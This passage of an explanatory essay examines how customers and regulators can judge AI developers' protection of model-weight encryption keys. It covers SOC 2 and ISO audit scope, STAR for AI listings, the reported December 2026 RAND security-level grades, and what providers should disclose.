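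Microsoft and Zendesk, a customer-service software company, were the first to reach STAR for AI Level 2, in November 2025. By June 2026 only one more company, the security firm Andesite, had done so, according to BriefGlance's *Andesite AI Secures Cloud Security Alliance AI-STAR Level 2 Certification*. Microsoft's statement about its listing came from a manager of the Microsoft 365 platform, so a customer should check which Microsoft product the listing covers before relying on it.

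A missing Level 2 listing is weak evidence against a provider, because the programme is about a year old and a company with excellent key management may not have applied.

### SOC 2 reports and ISO/IEC 27001 certificates

Most large customers first ask for a SOC 2 report, which is written by an accounting firm. For a Type I report, the firm judges only whether the company's controls were suitably designed on a particular date. For a Type II report, it also tests whether the controls worked effectively over a period, often six or twelve months.

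A Type II report lists each control, the auditor's test and the result. An invented line about keys might read as follows.

| Control | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Only authorised staff can administer encryption keys | Inspected the list of administrators for the production account, and the approvals for five of them | No exceptions |

This is evidence that five administrators had approval. It doesn't show whether the list was complete, whether it included more people than necessary, or who could administer keys in the research account. It also covers only administrators, while a thief would be at least as interested in who can unwrap data keys. A record that the auditor sent unwrap requests from three unauthorised accounts on two dates, and that the KMS refused them all, would be much more useful.

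If a provider commissions one six-month report a year, nobody tests the other six months. The six engineers in the earlier example kept emergency access from March to July, so a report on September to February would not cover any of that period.

An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate shows that an accredited firm examined the company's system for managing information security. It normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year. The certificate is usually a page or two long and doesn't list tests. The customer should ask for the statement of applicability too, in which the company lists the standard's controls and justifies leaving any out. Even if the statement includes control 8.24 on cryptography, the customer still has to ask what the company's rules for keys are.

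### What the scope leaves out

Every SOC 2 report and ISO certificate covers a defined set of systems. Anthropic lists ISO/IEC 27001, ISO/IEC 42001, and SOC 2 Type I and Type II among its credentials on a page about commercial products such as Claude for Work and its API, and directs users of its consumer products to a separate page. Customers can request the documents to check the exact scope.

A certificate's scope can be very narrow. According to StackPosture, OpenAI's certificate under PCI DSS, the security standard for payment cards, covers only the parts of ChatGPT that support delegated payments. That scope is sensible for a payment standard, but a customer who saw only the logo would not know about it.

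Suppose a provider's SOC 2 report covers "the systems that deliver the API and the business chat service". The table shows how a customer might interpret that scope for different keys.

| Key | Covered? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Wrapping key for customers' conversations | Very likely | The service stores the conversations |
| Wrapping key for production weights | Unclear | The serving machines are in scope, but the auditor may have tested only the protection of customers' data |
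| Wrapping key for research checkpoints | Probably not | Training and research clusters don't deliver the service |
| Archived keys for retired models | Probably not | The service no longer uses them |
| Keys in a cloud company's HSMs | Partly | The provider can leave the cloud company's own controls to that company's report |

This scope isn't dishonest, because customers pay for these reports indirectly and mostly want to know whether their own data is safe. An unreleased checkpoint may contain none of their records, but its theft could harm people who have never been customers and who have no contract that would let them ask for a wider audit.

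Customers can learn more by asking specific questions. Vague answers are common, so it helps to know in advance what a proper answer would include.

| Question | A useful answer | An answer that settles nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Did the audit include training clusters, research checkpoints and archived keys? | Yes or no for each | "It covered all relevant systems" |
| How did the auditor find the keys? | By comparing the KMS with stored files | "We supplied a list" |
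| How many people and programs can unwrap data keys for your newest model? | A number and a date | "Only authorised staff" |
| Which requests did the auditor see refused? | The kinds of account and the dates | "Strong access controls are in place" |
| Which months did the audit cover, and what has happened since? | Exact dates and later changes | "Our report is current" |
| What exceptions concerned keys? | A list, with the date of each fix | "The auditor's opinion was favourable" |
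| Which key controls does your cloud company operate? | A list, with that company's latest report | "Our cloud is certified" |

Exceptions in an audit report matter even when the auditor's overall opinion is favourable, because a single one may be the wrongful key unwrap that exposed a model.

A small customer may get no answer to most of these questions, but a bank that spends millions on the service can require answers in its contract.

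### What the laboratories claim about their weights

Providers' safety frameworks and risk reports are more likely than a SOC 2 report to discuss the theft of weights. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at protecting weights. They included two-party authorisation for access to the weights and limits on the rate of outgoing network traffic. The 2025 revision of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends RAND security levels for models with particular dangerous capabilities.

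Anthropic's statement is more useful to an auditor of keys, because the auditor can test two-party authorisation. The auditor could ask a single engineer to request a checkpoint's data key and confirm that the KMS denies the request. The auditor should also check whether the rule covers changes to the key's permissions. Google DeepMind's approach covers more kinds of attack, but the level it recommends is a target and doesn't show who can decrypt the weights today.

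In an August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Anthropic described sophisticated insiders, and state attackers who combine previously unknown software flaws, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. It added that no leading developer meets that standard and that it was investing heavily to meet it.

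This admission is probably better evidence than any of the certificates, since a company has little reason to exaggerate its own weaknesses. It is also consistent with the two-party rule, which should stop one careless or dishonest engineer, though a skilled insider might get around it by taking over a colleague's account or altering the approval system. The admission gives auditors a reason to spend more time on the key officers, the administrators of the serving system and anyone who can change the software that enforces the rule.

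### The RAND-level grades of December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 on RAND's five-level scale. Level 3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders. Georgakopoulos (2026), in *Σοβαρά κενά κυβερνοασφάλειας στα μοντέλα AI των OpenAI και Anthropic*, attributes the reported grades to two sources who knew the results. According to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), the grades mean the companies can handle routine attacks but remain exposed to advanced espionage by states such as China.

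Besides two unnamed sources, the newspaper quoted Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council at the White House and has researched how both companies handle security. She said the companies "are not even fully at Rand SL-3", but the news accounts don't explain which requirements she thinks they miss. Reuters could not independently verify the report, and neither company immediately answered its request for comment, according to Faisal.

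Anthropic disputed how the newspaper characterised the assessments. According to Faisal, it said RAND had conducted them without access to Anthropic's internal systems. If so, the reviewers could not have read a key policy in the KMS, searched the logs or watched the KMS refuse a request. They could still have learned much from interviews, documents and former employees. Their overall grade may well be correct, and it agrees with Anthropic's own August report, at least about attacks by states. But a review without internal access is weak evidence about keys.

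Even a grade based on full access would reveal little about keys, because RAND's levels cover every way of stealing weights, including physical theft. Suppose two companies get the same grade, just below level 3. At the first, 200 researchers can decrypt the best model, but the buildings and suppliers are very secure. The second doesn't let any staff decrypt its best model, but it buys servers from suppliers it has never checked. An auditor of keys would be alarmed by the first company and fairly satisfied with the second.

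The grade also applies to the company, not to a particular model, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) points out. A laboratory might protect its newest model with a tightly restricted key and an older one with a key that half the engineers can use. A customer who wants to know about keys should ask which level 3 requirements the company does not meet, and especially whether any staff can still read weights directly.

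Mehta (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that, according to Rosen, better security would require isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control of suppliers and restricting employees' access. These measures could slow model development. Restricting access is the measure most closely tied to keys, and it is probably one of the easier ones, since removing an unused permission takes almost no work. It becomes harder when researchers need the weights, for instance to study how a model works internally, because somebody then has to build the limited interface that level 3 requires.

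Mehta also quotes Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, as saying that the laboratories should "be required to do a lot more". Such a requirement would work only if somebody could check compliance, and the companies have some good reasons not to publish the evidence.

### How much a provider should disclose

A full audit report would help an attacker. It might name the key officers, whom a criminal could then bribe or impersonate, and describe a missing alert that the provider won't add for months. Providers are right to keep such details secret.

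Outsiders can't check a provider's summary of how it controls its keys. If a careful provider and a careless one can both truthfully publish the same sentence about restricting access to keys, customers can't reward the careful one, and the careless one has less reason to improve.

Cryptographers have long answered the argument for secrecy with Auguste Kerckhoffs's nineteenth-century principle that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. This is a strong reason to publish which algorithms a provider uses, and a fairly good one to publish the general rules for its keys. It doesn't justify publishing the names of employees, who can be bribed however good the cipher is, or weaknesses that haven't been fixed.

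The better question is therefore which details should go to whom.

| Detail | Value to an attacker | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Systems, keys and months that the audit covered | Low | Everyone |
| Number of people and programs that can unwrap | Low | Everyone |
| Number of exceptions, and how many remain open | Low | Everyone |
| Full key policies and test results | Moderate | Auditors, regulators, large customers |
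| Names of key officers | High | Auditors |
| Details of open weaknesses | High | Auditors and regulators |

Publishing the number of authorised people could embarrass a company with a large number, such as 200, into reducing it. A large number might also tempt attackers, but they can probably guess that the company has this problem from its job advertisements.

Confidential reports are the most common compromise. Companies normally share SOC 2 reports, for example, only with customers who agree to keep them private. A knowledgeable customer can learn a lot from one. But customers can't discuss the reports publicly with each other, many lack the expertise to notice a narrow scope, and each extra recipient makes a leak more likely. A provider with thousands of customers will therefore tend to keep the report general.

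Regulators such as the EU's AI Office can see more evidence and can require providers to show it. But they are short of staff, and a regulator that collected detailed reports from all the leading laboratories would become an attractive target for spies. The regulator could lower that risk by having its inspectors read the most sensitive evidence on the provider's premises and take away only their conclusions.

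A published scope statement would help everyone else. For an invented provider, it could be as short as this:

- The audit covered January to December 2026 and every key for unreleased weights, production weights, training prompts and inference logs, including archived keys.
- It left out the HSMs that the cloud company operates.
- On 31 December, three programs and no staff could unwrap data keys for unreleased weights. Four people could propose changes to those permissions, and each change needed a second person's approval.
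- The auditor sent 40 requests that should have failed. The KMS refused all 40.
- The auditor found five exceptions, of which one remains open.

An attacker would gain little from this list. A customer could compare it with another provider's, and a regulator could punish the company if it were false. The auditor should sign the statement, because otherwise it is another self-assessment.

The provider could also commit itself to the full report without publishing it. It would combine the report *R* with a long random number *s* and publish the hash

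*h* = Hash(*s*, *R*)

If a regulator later obtains *R* and *s*, it can recompute *h* and confirm that the provider has not rewritten the report since publication. The random number stops outsiders from testing guesses about the contents. The hash doesn't show whether the report was accurate, so it can't replace the auditor's signature.

A similar scope statement would have made the December grades much easier to interpret. RAND could have listed which systems its reviewers saw and whether they examined any key permissions, without revealing any weaknesses. The public has only a grade from two unnamed reviewers and a company's reply that they had no internal access.
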